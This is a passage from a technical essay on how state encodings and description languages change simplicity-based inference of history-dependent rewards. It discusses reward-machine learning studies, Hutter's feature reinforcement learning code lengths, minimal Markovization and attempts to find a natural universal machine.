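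Gruber and colleagues point out that the gap exceeds any difference between two reasonable measures of size, so it remains if we count transitions instead of states. But it depends heavily on the pushdown automaton's ability to guess. If a *deterministic* pushdown automaton recognises a set of strings that some finite automaton can also recognise, the smallest such finite automaton is at most triple-exponential in the size of the pushdown automaton.

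Suppose one observer writes rewards as grammars and another writes them as finite automata. Some rewards with short grammars need automata so long to describe that the second observer gives them a prior probability of practically zero. The second observer also has no general method for working out from the grammar how large an automaton to search for.

### Counting states or counting symbols

The number of memory states is a reasonable guide to how much computation a solver needs if it lists every state, but it is harder to defend as evidence about what an agent wants. Suppose someone tosses coins to fill in the table for a 20-state machine on the town tour. The table has 200 entries, each with 5 bits for the next state and 1 for the reward, so it takes 1,200 bits. The table for the landmark reward is 101,200 bits longer, so a prior based on table length overwhelmingly favours the random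 machine. Yet the landmark reward takes only 104 bits as a formula, while nearly all such random machines need around 1,000 bits in any language, because there are so many of them. Most people would surely find "visit all ten landmarks" the more plausible goal.

Formula length has the opposite weakness. The landmarks have short formulas, but the logic can't express parity, and whether Revisit looks simple depends on whether the formulas refer to the future or the past. An observer who finds no good formula for an agent's behaviour should therefore check whether the logic can express the likely candidate rewards. The same applies to any system that infers tasks by searching through formulas or automata, since it can't find a reward that its language can't express.

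Factored memory avoids the worst penalties in both main examples and is probably the fairest of these languages for comparing Markovian and history-dependent rewards. The comparison must still count the update rules, and its result depends on which operators have their own symbols. Differences of a few dozen bits, such as those saved by a special symbol for parity, therefore reflect the notation more than the agent. A ranking is safer to rely on if it stays the same when both rewards are rewritten as tables, formulas and flags.

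## Has the encoding changed what was inferred from behaviour?

To infer tasks from demonstrations, researchers must choose a language for describing the tasks. In one case, researchers kept the same demonstrations but changed the language, and they inferred a different task. They also changed part of the search method, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

### Two walks across a grid

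Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on an 8 by 8 grid with tiles for lava, water, drying and recharging. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down regardless. Its true task is to reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it touches water, to visit a drying tile before recharging. The researchers gave the method two demonstrations, one in which the agent slips into the water, goes to a drying tile and carries on, and one in which it takes a direct route.

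The candidate tasks are finite automata that read the colours along a path and accept or reject it at the end. The program looks for the automaton with the lowest *energy*, which is the total length of a two-part code: the automaton's size plus the *surprise* of the demonstrations, assuming a fairly competent agent with that task. The search repeats three steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with all the examples labelled so far. At first there are none.
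2. Work out how an agent with that task would plan, and find a path whose label makes the demonstrations surprising.
3. Flip the label of that path and add it to the examples.

Suppose the current candidate only requires recharging and avoiding lava. The trip to the drying tile is then surprising, because the agent could have gone straight from the water to recharge. Once the program labels that shortcut a failure, the next automaton has to reject it, and a small automaton can do so by tracking whether the agent is wet. The program found the drying rule this way. In a second experiment, where the rules about lava and recharging were built in, the program needed one unfinished demonstration and fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton.

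The inferred automaton still differs from the true task, mainly in which paths it accepts after a visit to one particular colour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute this largely to the grid and the 15-step planning horizon, which together make one tile act as a dead end. Automata that differ in what they allow after the dead end predict the same behaviour, and many of them have exactly the same energy. More demonstrations in the same grid wouldn't help much, so the choice among these automata depends on their sizes and on chance.

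### The same walks with the task split up

In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) reran the search on the same example, but described a task as a set of small automata that must all accept the path. The old and new languages can express the same tasks, since a single automaton is a set of one and several automata can be multiplied into one large one. They differ only in how long the descriptions are. The search now returned three small automata that together match the true task exactly, whereas the earlier automaton had allowed a visit to one colour after a visit to a different colour, which the task forbids. Both versions took about the same time and needed a similar number of labelled examples.

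A smaller example from Lauffer and colleagues shows how much the lengths can differ. An agent has two jobs, each of the form "see this colour before that one", and may interleave them. A single automaton for both jobs has nine states, as expected if each job has three stages (nothing seen yet, first colour seen, both seen in order), because the automaton needs a state for every combination of stages.

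Their size formula adds ln k + 2 ln m for each transition from one state to another, where k is the number of colours and m the number of states, and nothing for transitions that stay in the same state. With three stages per job and four different colours, the single automaton has 12 transitions between states, which account for 69 of its total size of about 84. The pair has only four, each adding less because m is smaller, and its total size is about 29. The difference of 55 is about 80 bits, since the formula uses natural logarithms. Under a simplicity prior, this gives odds of roughly 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of the pair.

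Sets of automata describe the grid task briefly because the researchers stated it as a list of rules that must all hold. The same language would not suit every task. If the agent had to finish *either* of the two ordering jobs, a single automaton would need only five states (four combinations of unfinished stages and one for success), and splitting it up would not obviously shorten the description.

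It is also unclear how much of the improvement in the grid came from the new lengths, because Lauffer and colleagues also replaced the component that finds small automata. The new component has to work differently because "smallest" is ambiguous for a set. For example, two automata with three states each are neither larger nor smaller than one with two states and one with four. The component therefore returns every solution in which no automaton could be made smaller without making another larger.

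Writing both the automaton from the first study and the true task in each of the two languages could show which explanation is right. This requires only two surprise values and four sizes, because the surprise of the demonstrations depends on the task and not on how it is written. If the true task has the lower energy even as a single automaton, the first search missed it. If it has the lower energy only when split up, the change of language explains the different result.

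### Penalties that don't look like penalties

An encoding that uses no bits for self-loops favours memory that changes once and then stays the same. For the observer who records only changes in the switch's position, an automaton for "the switch has changed at least once" has one transition between states, while an automaton for "the switch is on" has two, one in each direction. Both take 8 bits as full tables. When self-loops take no bits, the second automaton needs 3 bits more than the first, which gives odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the first.

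Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also edited the labelled paths before looking for an automaton. They deleted blank tiles and merged runs of the same colour into one. They report that their random-search baseline needed both edits to work, and that merging biases the result towards automata that don't count. The edits also make some rewards impossible to represent. For the coffee reward with the three-step limit, deleting the empty steps turns a delivery after two steps and a delivery after five into the same sequence, "request, delivery", so no automaton can accept one and reject the other. Merging likewise rules out parity, because two changes in a row become one. In effect such rewards have a prior probability of zero, although the size formula doesn't exclude them.

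### A prior on table entries

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines with numerical rewards. Their prior treats each table entry separately. An entry keeps the machine in the same internal state with probability 3/5 and gives zero reward with probability 3/4. The remaining 2/5 is split equally among the other states, and the remaining 1/4 equally among the other rewards. They started with a uniform prior but found this one more useful.

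The experiments used three gridworlds. In Recharge, an expert heads for a recharging station, avoids lava and should dry off with a towel if it gets wet. In Coffee, the expert brings coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. Multi Coffee adds a choice between weak coffee, which gives a reward of 1, and strong coffee, which gives 2. For each gridworld, a new agent was trained on the reward inferred by the best of three searches, and its return was measured under the true reward.

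| | Recharge | Coffee | Multi Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states (given in advance) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations × steps | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| New agent's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The new agent could beat the expert because the expert made deliberate mistakes. The inferred machine was exactly right for Coffee. For Multi Coffee it had one wrong transition: stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee led to the state for weak coffee instead of ending the run. In Recharge the machine left out the history-dependent part and rewarded recharging while wet. This didn't hurt the agent's performance because its best route didn't pass through water.

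Topper and colleagues attribute the Recharge error to how rarely the expert recharged while wet, but their scoring rule may also have contributed. It raises the likelihood of the demonstrations to the power 1/T, with T = 200 for Recharge, and leaves the prior unchanged. They chose this rule because they assumed a nearly perfect expert, which makes likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior would otherwise have no effect. Under the rule, however, it takes 200 bits of evidence to offset one bit of prior. With three internal states, the prior probability of staying in the same state is three times that of moving to a particular other state, a difference of 1.6 bits. Overturning it takes about 317 bits of evidence, which a situation that rarely comes up may not supply.

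The size of the preference also varies a good deal between systems. With four states and four labels, a move to another state takes 6 more bits than a self-loop in the automaton encoding and about 2.2 more under the table prior. The odds against the same arrow in a diagram are therefore 64 to 1 under the encoding and 4.5 to 1 under the prior.

These experiments can't show whether simplicity favours Markovian or history-dependent rewards, because the number of internal states was an input. The program therefore never compared one-state machines, which have no memory, with larger ones. A reward that is Markovian over the labels needs only one internal state. When the program considers only machines with three states, all reachable, it can represent such a reward only as three states that give the same reward for the same label, with at least two unnecessary transitions between them.

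One also can't just apply the same prior to machines of different sizes. Each additional state adds an entry for every label, and each entry multiplies the prior by at most 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.45. With five labels, another state would therefore lower the log prior by at least 5.8 bits, a penalty that nobody chose for comparing machines of different sizes. The formula also divides by zero when there is only one state. Topper and colleagues say it would be better to learn the number of states, and point to a sampling method that can move between models of different sizes.

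### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems do compare sizes. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume the observer knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, after every sequence of labels up to a certain length. If the agent behaves differently in the same state after two sequences, the machine must be in a different internal state after each. Their program starts with one internal state and adds another only when no machine of the current size satisfies the constraints.

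A Markovian reward is tried first and rejected if the behaviour depends on history at all. Among the machines that fit, the one with the fewest internal states is always preferred, however complicated its transitions are. This amounts to an unlimited penalty in bits for each extra state, but the penalty applies only when choosing between machines that explain the behaviour perfectly.

In their first test, a robot patrols four rooms in order. The program recovers the true machine, up to the naming of its internal states, with or without merging repeated labels. Merging reduces the number of constraints from 168,341 to 7,264. It made some other tasks impossible to express, but it is harmless here because the patrol doesn't depend on how long the robot stays in a room.

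In another test, the smallest machine that fits the behaviour isn't the true one. A robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then a second, without passing through a forbidden third. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four internal states, two of which stand for success and failure. In both of these the robot acts at random, because its actions can no longer change its reward. With four internal states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit the behaviour, and the program also finds one with only three. As with the dead end in the coloured grid, the observer can't tell from the behaviour what the reward is once the agent's choices no longer affect it, so it chooses among the candidates by preferring smaller machines.

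In all these systems, the researchers supply the labels. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop that assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their program is given only which of 16 grid cells the robot visits, and infers both the machine and the grouping of cells into labels. On the patrol task it finds 36 solutions, which are the true solution under every permitted renaming of its four internal states and four labels. On a warehouse task it also recovers the true solution up to renaming. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, also learn the events that drive the machine, using visual demonstrations. Both systems therefore learn part of the encoding. But grouping cells under a label alters the encoding less than recording changes instead of positions would, because the label depends only on the current cell.

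Inference can also penalise longer memory without a prior against it. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) infers rewards from mice that choose between two water spouts, one of which is correct at any time. The state lists the last few choices and whether each was correct. Going from three trials to six raises the number of states from 64 to 4,096 but adds no recorded choices, which leaves too little data for each state. An observer who picks the history length that works best will therefore tend to pick a short one, however much the mice remember. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), a fuller version of the patrol study, extends that study's method to finite sets of demonstrations and also applies it to mouse data.

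### What a controlled test would need

We found no study, including these, that systematically varied the state encoding and the description language on one data set. The switch would be a good place to start, because it is small enough that experimenters could score every candidate instead of searching.

The candidates should be reward functions on histories, each listed once. A reward machine that reads a 0 or a 1 has four possible tables with one internal state and 256 with two. Experimenters could list all of these machines twice, once reading positions and once reading changes, and then remove duplicate reward functions. Any machine in one encoding has a counterpart in the other with at most twice as many internal states, because the counterpart needs to track only one more bit, either the previous position or the parity of the changes so far. So every candidate has a table of at most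 four internal states, or 24 bits, in both encodings. The list has to include machines with one internal state, or the test would repeat the problem of a fixed size.

Researchers would compute the probability of the robot's behaviour once for each candidate and use that number in every condition. The conditions would pair each of the two encodings with each of several description languages, such as full tables, automata with free self-loops, sets of automata, and flags with update rules. Any difference in the results must then come from description length. Merging repeated symbols should be a separate condition, since it can remove a candidate.

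The experimenters also have to vary the robot's true reward. If they always choose tasks they can state as a list of rules, a language built for such lists will look good, as may have happened in the coloured grid. Each combination of encoding and language should be tested on some true rewards that it describes briefly and some that it describes at length.

The effect of the encoding also depends on the amount of data. At the earlier rate of about half a bit per informative decision, an observer of the switch would need about a dozen such decisions to overcome the 6-bit gap between the full tables. An effect that brief hardly matters when someone watches a robot all day, but it matters a great deal for a method that works from two demonstrations.

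Finally, the test should require predictions in situations where the leading candidates disagree. The 2026 program of Shehab and colleagues finds such situations by searching for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining machines treat as equivalent and the other half as different. In the warehouse, over 150,000 labelled machines fitted the shortest histories, and in every trial with the larger sample of machines, questions about such pairs left only the true machine and its renamings. Nobody knows the true reward for mice, so the test could score only how well each condition predicts choices not given to the program.

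## Can the environment or the smallest sufficient memory pick out the right state?

Even with the results of such a test, an observer would need a reason to prefer one encoding to another. One proposal is to keep exactly as much memory as the reward requires. Another is to choose the state that gives the shortest combined description of the environment and the rewards.

### The smallest memory

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. The procedure described earlier for building the smallest machine puts equivalent histories in the same class. John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this idea in the 1950s to study formal languages.

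If two histories leave a machine in the same memory state, the machine gives the same rewards on every continuation, so each memory state corresponds to a single class. A machine with exactly as many memory states as there are classes is therefore identical to the machine whose states are the classes, except for the names of the states.

*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives the theorem that, for automata that accept or reject, the smallest deterministic automaton is unique up to the labelling of its states. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) connects this to rewards by translating any reward machine into such an automaton with one extra state. The automaton reads pairs of a label and a reward, and moves permanently to the extra state as soon as a reward differs from the one the machine would have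 given.

This removes one kind of arbitrariness. The coffee robot's reward has two classes whether a designer stores one bit, several redundant bits or the whole list of past events, and renaming the memory states changes nothing. But nondeterministic automata can have several different smallest forms. Also, if some labels can never follow others, a designer can fill in the table entries for those cases in any way, so several machines of the smallest size may give the right reward on every history that can occur.

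The larger problem is that the number of classes depends on how the base state is encoded. For the switch, reward A (a point when it is on) has one class if the observer records positions and two if the observer records changes. Reward B (a point when it has just changed) has two classes if the observer records positions and one if the observer records changes. The two observers agree on which histories are possible, but disagree about when two histories have continued *in the same way*. Suppose one switch goes from off to on and another stays on. In positions, both histories continue with a 1. In changes, the first continues with a 1 and the second with a 0. Equivalence is defined in terms of "the same continuation", and the encoding determines which continuations count as the same.

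The number of internal states can differ even when everyone records positions. In *Reward Machines* (2020), labels describe a whole transition, meaning the old state, the action and the new state. A reward that depends only on the transition, such as B, then needs just one internal state. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), labels describe only an action and a state. Under this definition, B needs two internal states if someone other than the robot works the switch, because the robot's action then doesn't reveal the change. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first leaves one step of memory out of the count by putting it in the label.

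One can also define the smallest machine by behaviour. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies prescribe the same actions after every history in a given model of the environment, and call the one with the fewest internal states minimal. A change in the environment's dynamics can change which machines are equivalent, and therefore which is minimal. But the model of the environment already includes a set of states, so this definition doesn't choose between positions and changes either.

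### Paying for the dynamics as well

Marcus Hutter, who also proposed AIXI, wanted an agent to find its own states. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, considers maps Φ from histories to states and scores each map by a code length. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term for the map itself:

Cost(Φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ).

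Here h is the history so far, and CL is a length in bits. To encode a list of n symbols of m kinds, Hutter uses

n · H + ((m − 1)/2) · log₂ n

bits, where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol in the best code based on them. The second part pays for stating the frequencies. An estimate from n observations is only accurate to about 1/√n, so half of log₂ n bits per frequency is enough. The method makes a separate list of successor states for each pair of a state and an action, and a separate list of rewards for each kind of transition.

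The first two terms pull in opposite directions. With a single state, the states cost nothing to encode, but any pattern in the rewards that depends on the past is lost. With the whole history as the state, no state ever repeats, so there are no frequencies to learn from. Hutter illustrates the balance with a sequence of fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, in which the reward is twice the previous toss plus the latest one. For 1,000 steps, Hutter's formulas give these lengths:

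| Tosses stored in the state | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| The last one | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| The last two | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| The last three | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Two tosses determine the reward, and the code is shortest with two. A third adds only transitions whose frequencies have to be learned.

The agent observes its rewards in this method, whereas the observers in earlier sections had to infer them from behaviour. Without rewards, only the first and third terms remain, and mapping every history to the same state minimises them. An observer who doesn't see the rewards can still compare two states that each preserve the whole record, such as the switch's positions and its changes, because both codes then describe the same events.

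### The switch again, with probabilities

Suppose passers-by work the switch while the robot watches. In the first case, the switch changes position with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever its current position. Predicting the next position from the current one then takes 0.469 bits per step, the entropy of a 10% chance. Predicting the next change from the latest one takes the same number of bits, because the latest change is irrelevant. Stating the frequencies takes about 0.7 bits more for positions than for changes, however long the robot watches. Both descriptions are Markovian, and the environment gives no real reason to prefer either.

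Now suppose that the switch changes with probability 0.1 when it is off and 0.5 when it is on. The costs come out as follows:

1. In the long run, the switch goes on as often as it goes off. It must therefore be off 5/6 of the time, since 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/6 × 0.5.
2. With the position as the state, a step costs 0.469 bits when the switch is off and 1 bit when it is on. The average is 5/6 × 0.469 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 0.557 bits.
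3. With only the latest change as the state, the observer has to guess the position. Just after a change, on and off are equally likely, so the chance of another change is 0.3. After a step without a change, the switch is off with probability 0.9, so the chance of a change is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.
4. Changes happen on 1/6 of steps. The entropies of 30% and 14% chances are 0.881 and 0.584 bits, so the average is 1/6 × 0.881 + 5/6 × 0.584 ≈ 0.634 bits.

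The difference is about 0.076 bits per step, or 76 bits in 1,000 steps. Stating the frequencies takes the same number of bits in both cases, because the two positions occur in the same proportions as the two values of the latest change. Storing the last two changes reduces the description length to 0.622 bits per step but adds about 6 bits for frequencies, so the difference after 1,000 steps is still 70 bits.

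An observer who records changes can close the gap by using the parity of the number of changes so far as the state, since that parity is the position. Describing this map adds a fixed number of bits to the third term, while the number of bits saved grows with every step. The environment can therefore override the observer's encoding here, and by far more than the 6 bits that separated the two switch rewards in table form. The method has no built-in bias towards positions. If the switch changes with probability 0.5 just after a change and 0.1 otherwise, the latest change is the better state by about 93 bits in 1,000 steps.

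But the 76 bits are evidence about how the switch moves. We have to include the rewards to see whether those bits also help rank A and B. The next table gives the total bits for states and rewards over 1,000 steps, excluding the small number needed to state the frequencies and maps.

| Chance of a change | Reward paid | One state | Position | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 1,000 | 469 | 1,469 |
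| 0.1 | B | 469 | 469 | 469 |
| 0.1 when off, 0.5 when on | A | 650 | 557.5 | 1,115 |
| 0.1 when off, 0.5 when on | B | 650 | 557.5 | 633.7 |

If the switch gives rewards according to A, they break the earlier tie in favour of positions. If it gives them according to B, the tie remains, and a single state is marginally best because it has the fewest frequencies to encode. In the uneven environment, positions are best under both rewards. Hutter's 2009 code attaches rewards to transitions, and two successive positions show whether the switch has changed, so B requires no extra code length.

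The method therefore selects a state but doesn't determine which reward is simpler over it. Over positions, A is Markovian even if a Markovian reward may depend only on the current state, while B is Markovian only if the reward may depend on the transition. The 2008 version requires rewards to depend only on the current state. Under B, the position alone would then take 1,115 bits, and the best of these states would be the position together with the latest change, which takes 557.5 bits plus a few more for frequencies. That is the augmented state from the start of the comparison, with the previous position as its memory bit. Hutter remarks that this requirement isn't restrictive, because one can enlarge the state. That is correct for an agent that only wants to earn rewards, but not for an observer who is counting memory states.

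Even if we consider only rewards that depend on the current position, inferring from the 76 bits that A is the more probable reward also requires assuming that whoever set up the payments preferred rewards that have short descriptions in the variables that best predict the switch. That may be true of some designers, but nothing in the movements of the switch supports it.

### Where does the environment end?

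The result depends heavily on who works the switch. Earlier, the robot flipped it. The method encodes states *given* the actions, and once the observer knows whether the robot flipped the switch, both the next position and the next change are certain, so the states take no bits to predict in either encoding. If the robot flips the switch 10% of the time when it is off and half the time when it is on, the 76 bits describe its policy rather than the dynamics. The record of the switch could be identical whether the robot or something else flips it, so an observer must already have drawn the line between agent and environment to apply the method.

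The line between the environment and the reward is just as movable. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the separate reward function by treating each observation as an ordinary observation paired with a reward, which is possible whenever the reward takes finitely many values. This makes little difference to the number of bits Hutter's sum assigns to data, because the code length of a pair is the code length of one part plus that of the other given the first. But it can make a large difference to which states are available. If the switch gives rewards according to A, the latest reward equals the position, so an agent that records only changes and rewards can read the position from its record, while someone who watches the robot from outside and never sees the rewards cannot.

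Prediction can also require more memory than the reward does. *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in a house with two rooms. A room becomes dirty three days after its last cleaning. Each clean room earns 1 point per step, and moving or cleaning subtracts 1. A state that recorded only which rooms are clean would determine the reward for each action without any memory, but it wouldn't predict when a clean room will become dirty. Hutter's state therefore stores the robot's location and how long ago it cleaned each room, with four possible values per room, for a total of 32 states. So the smallest memory that suffices for the reward can differ from the smallest that suffices for both the reward and the dynamics, and someone who asks for "the" minimal state has to say which one they mean.

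That paper also changes the code to describe the state as separate features, the factored form discussed earlier, with each feature depending on only a few others. The total code length now includes a description of which features depend on which. The paper models the reward as a sum of one contribution per feature and computes the reward's code length from the squared errors of the best fit. Switching from the first code to the second can change how the same maps rank on the same data.

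### What happened in experiments

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, ran the first tests of the method. Their agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for a map with a low cost, and then learned to act with the states it had found. They tried it on four small problems:

- **A 4 × 4 grid.** The agent gets no information about its position and earns a point for reaching one corner. The search found 34 states.
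- **The tiger problem.** The agent can listen, with 85% accuracy, before opening one of two doors, which hide a tiger and some gold. The search found 39 states.
- **A cheese maze.** A simulated mouse sees only the walls around it, and several of the 11 cells look alike. The search found 43 states.
- **Kuhn poker.** This is a betting game with three cards. The search found 89 states.

The agent did better than two older methods that also build states from recent history. It roughly matched a third, MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over many possible maps, but took minutes rather than hours. So the states were good enough to act on, but they were not the smallest sufficient set. The mouse's maze has only 11 cells. In the tiger problem, the agent learned to listen twice and, if the results disagreed, a third time. That policy needs only six memory states: nothing heard yet, the tiger heard once on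 the left, once on the right, or once on each side, a decision to open the left door, and a decision to open the right door.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the criterion, weighting the code length of the states by 0.1 and that of the rewards by 0.9, and multiplying the penalty for stating frequencies by 0.1. They argue that with limited data the original penalty is often large enough to hide the best map, while with enough data the original weights would work. The change helped the agent, but the dynamics now count one-ninth as much as the rewards, so the 76-bit advantage of positions is equivalent to only about 8.5 bits of reward code. The preferred state can therefore depend on how the code is divided between rewards and dynamics, which hardly mattered for the unweighted sum.

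Their search was also limited to context trees, in which the state is some stretch of the most recent observations and actions. No finite stretch of recent changes reveals with certainty the parity of all changes so far, so an observer who recorded changes and used this search could not have found the switch's position, however much using it would have saved.

Hutter's 2009 paper also notes that the criterion probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, because it includes the code length of states that matter only for predicting rewards. The paper proposes a version that averages over the possible state sequences and encodes only the rewards, and lists as an open problem whether minimising this version is right.

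Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, calls the demand for approximately Markovian states "overly restrictive". An agent can merge two histories and still act well if each action has the same optimal value after both. An action's optimal value is the expected total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The merged states needn't predict one another. If the maps considered include every coarser version of each map, there is a unique coarsest one that preserves the optimal values, again up to renaming.

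For the robot that works its own switch, the result of this comparison between A and B depends on how actions are encoded, just as it earlier depended on how states were encoded. If the robot's actions are "flip" and "leave", B needs one state, because flipping is always best and always worth the same. A needs two, because the best action depends on the switch's position. If the actions are "turn on" and "turn off", A needs one state and B needs two. Hutter points out that one can rename actions differently after each history without changing the underlying problem, and can choose the names so that any given policy always takes the action with the same name.

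### Minimal Markovization

In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to exact states and look for the smallest one that makes both the rewards and the transitions Markovian. Their environments have a visible observation and a hidden mode. The probabilities of the next observation depend on the current observation and action but not on the mode. Each visible transition applies a fixed permutation to the modes, so it never sends two modes to the same one.

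The switch with an even 0.1 chance of a change is an example if the observer sees only changes. The position is the hidden mode. A change swaps the two modes, and a step without a change leaves them alone. The paper finds the smallest state in three stages:

1. For each observation, group the modes that give the same immediate reward for every action.
2. Split a group if some possible transition takes two of its members to different groups.
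3. Repeat until no group needs splitting.

The result is the *stable quotient*. By the main theorem, it is the coarsest grouping within each observation that preserves rewards and transitions, and every other exact grouping refines it. The observation and group together form a Markov decision process with the same optimal values as the full environment. An agent that knows its initial group needs as many memory symbols as the largest number of groups under any one observation. For the switch, the procedure keeps both modes separate under A and merges them under B.

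"Minimal" here means minimal for a chosen record, because the theorem takes the observations as given and never merges states across them. Under A, an observer of changes gets four states, two for each observation, although the latest change is irrelevant and two states would be enough. An observer of positions gets two states directly.

The requirement that transitions permute the modes also excludes many of these rewards. Repeating a permutation enough times returns every mode to where it started. If a request permuted the coffee robot's modes, some number of identical requests would restore the mode it had before anyone asked, and the robot would lose its reward for delivering. The requirement therefore excludes any memory that switches on and stays on. For a similar reason, it excludes B when the observer records positions, since each step overwrites the previous position. In the uneven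 environment, a record of changes doesn't qualify, because the probability of the next change depends on the hidden position.

Zhang and colleagues tested the construction in environments designed to meet their assumptions, and the results were consistent with the theorem. They describe the experiments as checks on the theory. In one environment, the procedure reduced 216 states to 25, and merging any further pair they tried broke the match with the original. In another, the correct final guess depends on the order in which the agent went round two loops. An agent that tracked the stable quotient needed three memory states when guessing and was always right. One that stored the complete sequence of loops had visited about 1,005 such states and succeeded 69% of the time within the same training budget. One that only counted the loops could do no better than chance when two sequences had the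 same counts in a different order.

Before training, the successful agent could return to the same hidden situation repeatedly and run diagnostic tests from there, which an outside observer usually cannot do. The paper proves that passive records can be insufficient, because two environments with different stable quotients can produce the same distribution of observations, actions and rewards if the agent never takes the action that would distinguish them. An observer who can only watch may therefore be unable to find the smallest state, even after deciding what to record and even if the rewards are visible.

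## Can the agent's own workings, or a natural language, settle it?

The environment and the reward don't determine how to record the state, so an observer might try to choose a description language directly. Some researchers have looked for a universal language that is more natural than the others. Another option is to use the terms the agent itself computes in, which would make simplicity a fact about that agent.

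### A random walk among computers

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank universal computers by how hard they are to imitate. A contrived universal computer, built like the language W, reserves the one-bit program 0 for one string of a million coin tosses. Random input produces that string about half the time on this computer, but with probability about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary one. The ordinary computer needs about a million extra bits to imitate the contrived one, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary computer. Perhaps unnatural computers are hard to imitate in general.

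To turn this into a ranking, Müller defines a random walk over universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads one random bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that computer. If only one value of the bit leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that route. The walk always moves from the contrived computer to the ordinary one, but returning requires a particular sequence of about a million bits. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares could serve as weights for averaging the probability of any string over all computers.

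It doesn't settle down. Müller constructs a series of computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into an ordinary universal computer if they are all zeros. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the series. All of them are universal, because each can get back to the ordinary one, but the chance of doing so halves at every stage. A walk that starts at M₁ stays in the series forever with probability

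(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.29.

In the long run, the share of time at any particular computer is therefore zero.

Excluding this series wouldn't help, because the method has a deeper problem. Suppose we rename the outputs of every computer by the same computable one-to-one rule. Each computer becomes another computer, but the chances of moving between them stay the same, since they depend only on the input. So if the walk had fixed shares, each output would have the same probability as its new name. Let the outputs be codes for rewards. If the rule swaps only the codes for A and B, the two switch rewards, then A and B would be equally probable. The same goes for any other pair, but infinitely many rewards can't all have the same positive probability.

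Smaller sets of computers can have fixed shares of the time. In Müller's example, every computer in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. If that string is two bits long, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the time. But whoever picks the set also picks which machine is favoured. Renaming the outputs also turns any suitable set into another equally suitable one.

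Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on the computer must fail, because people can encode the same objects as strings in different ways. The theorems cover only the random walk. The broader conclusion also assumes that no encoding is privileged, and someone with an independent reason for recording positions could reject that assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise regard agreeing on a natural machine as equivalent to agreeing on a natural encoding. The two observers of the switch disagree about which encoding is natural, so they can't use a natural machine to settle their dispute.

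### Do short translations exclude bad languages?

A more modest proposal is to accept only languages with short translations to and from a reference machine. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the objection that this only replaces the choice of language with a choice of reference machine, and lists translation lengths for several bad languages. In one of them, an agent with a horizon of m steps considers all policies equally good. Programs for the reference machine need only m extra bits in that language. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the reference machine and the number m.

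For small rewards, no reasonable limit on translation length would be sure to exclude every contrived language that reverses a comparison. The contrived language W reversed a comparison between rewards of 12 and 20 bits, and its two translations had to total at least 20 bits. The limit on the total would therefore have to be below 20 bits, which would exclude nearly everything except close variants of the reference language. For example, the Brainfuck interpreter in Tromp's language takes 829 bits, and that covers only one direction.

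### Can the language contain what the observer knows?

Ray Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a reference machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective alternative. In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (2009) recalls apparently finding one and then realising that it was useless. An observer can use the choice of machine to build in what they knew before seeing the data, and a machine fixed once for all problems leaves no room for this. Solomonoff compares a physician who diagnoses strictly by the book with one who also draws on experience with patients. A patient would do better with the second, even though a lawyer might prefer to defend the first in court.

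Suppose an observer has examined 100 earlier robots from the same manufacturer, and 80 of them earned points for changing the switch while 20 earned points for leaving it on. The observer might start with odds of 4 to 1 for B, which corresponds to a language in which B is two bits shorter than A. The two-bit difference comes from the earlier robots, not from the form of either reward.

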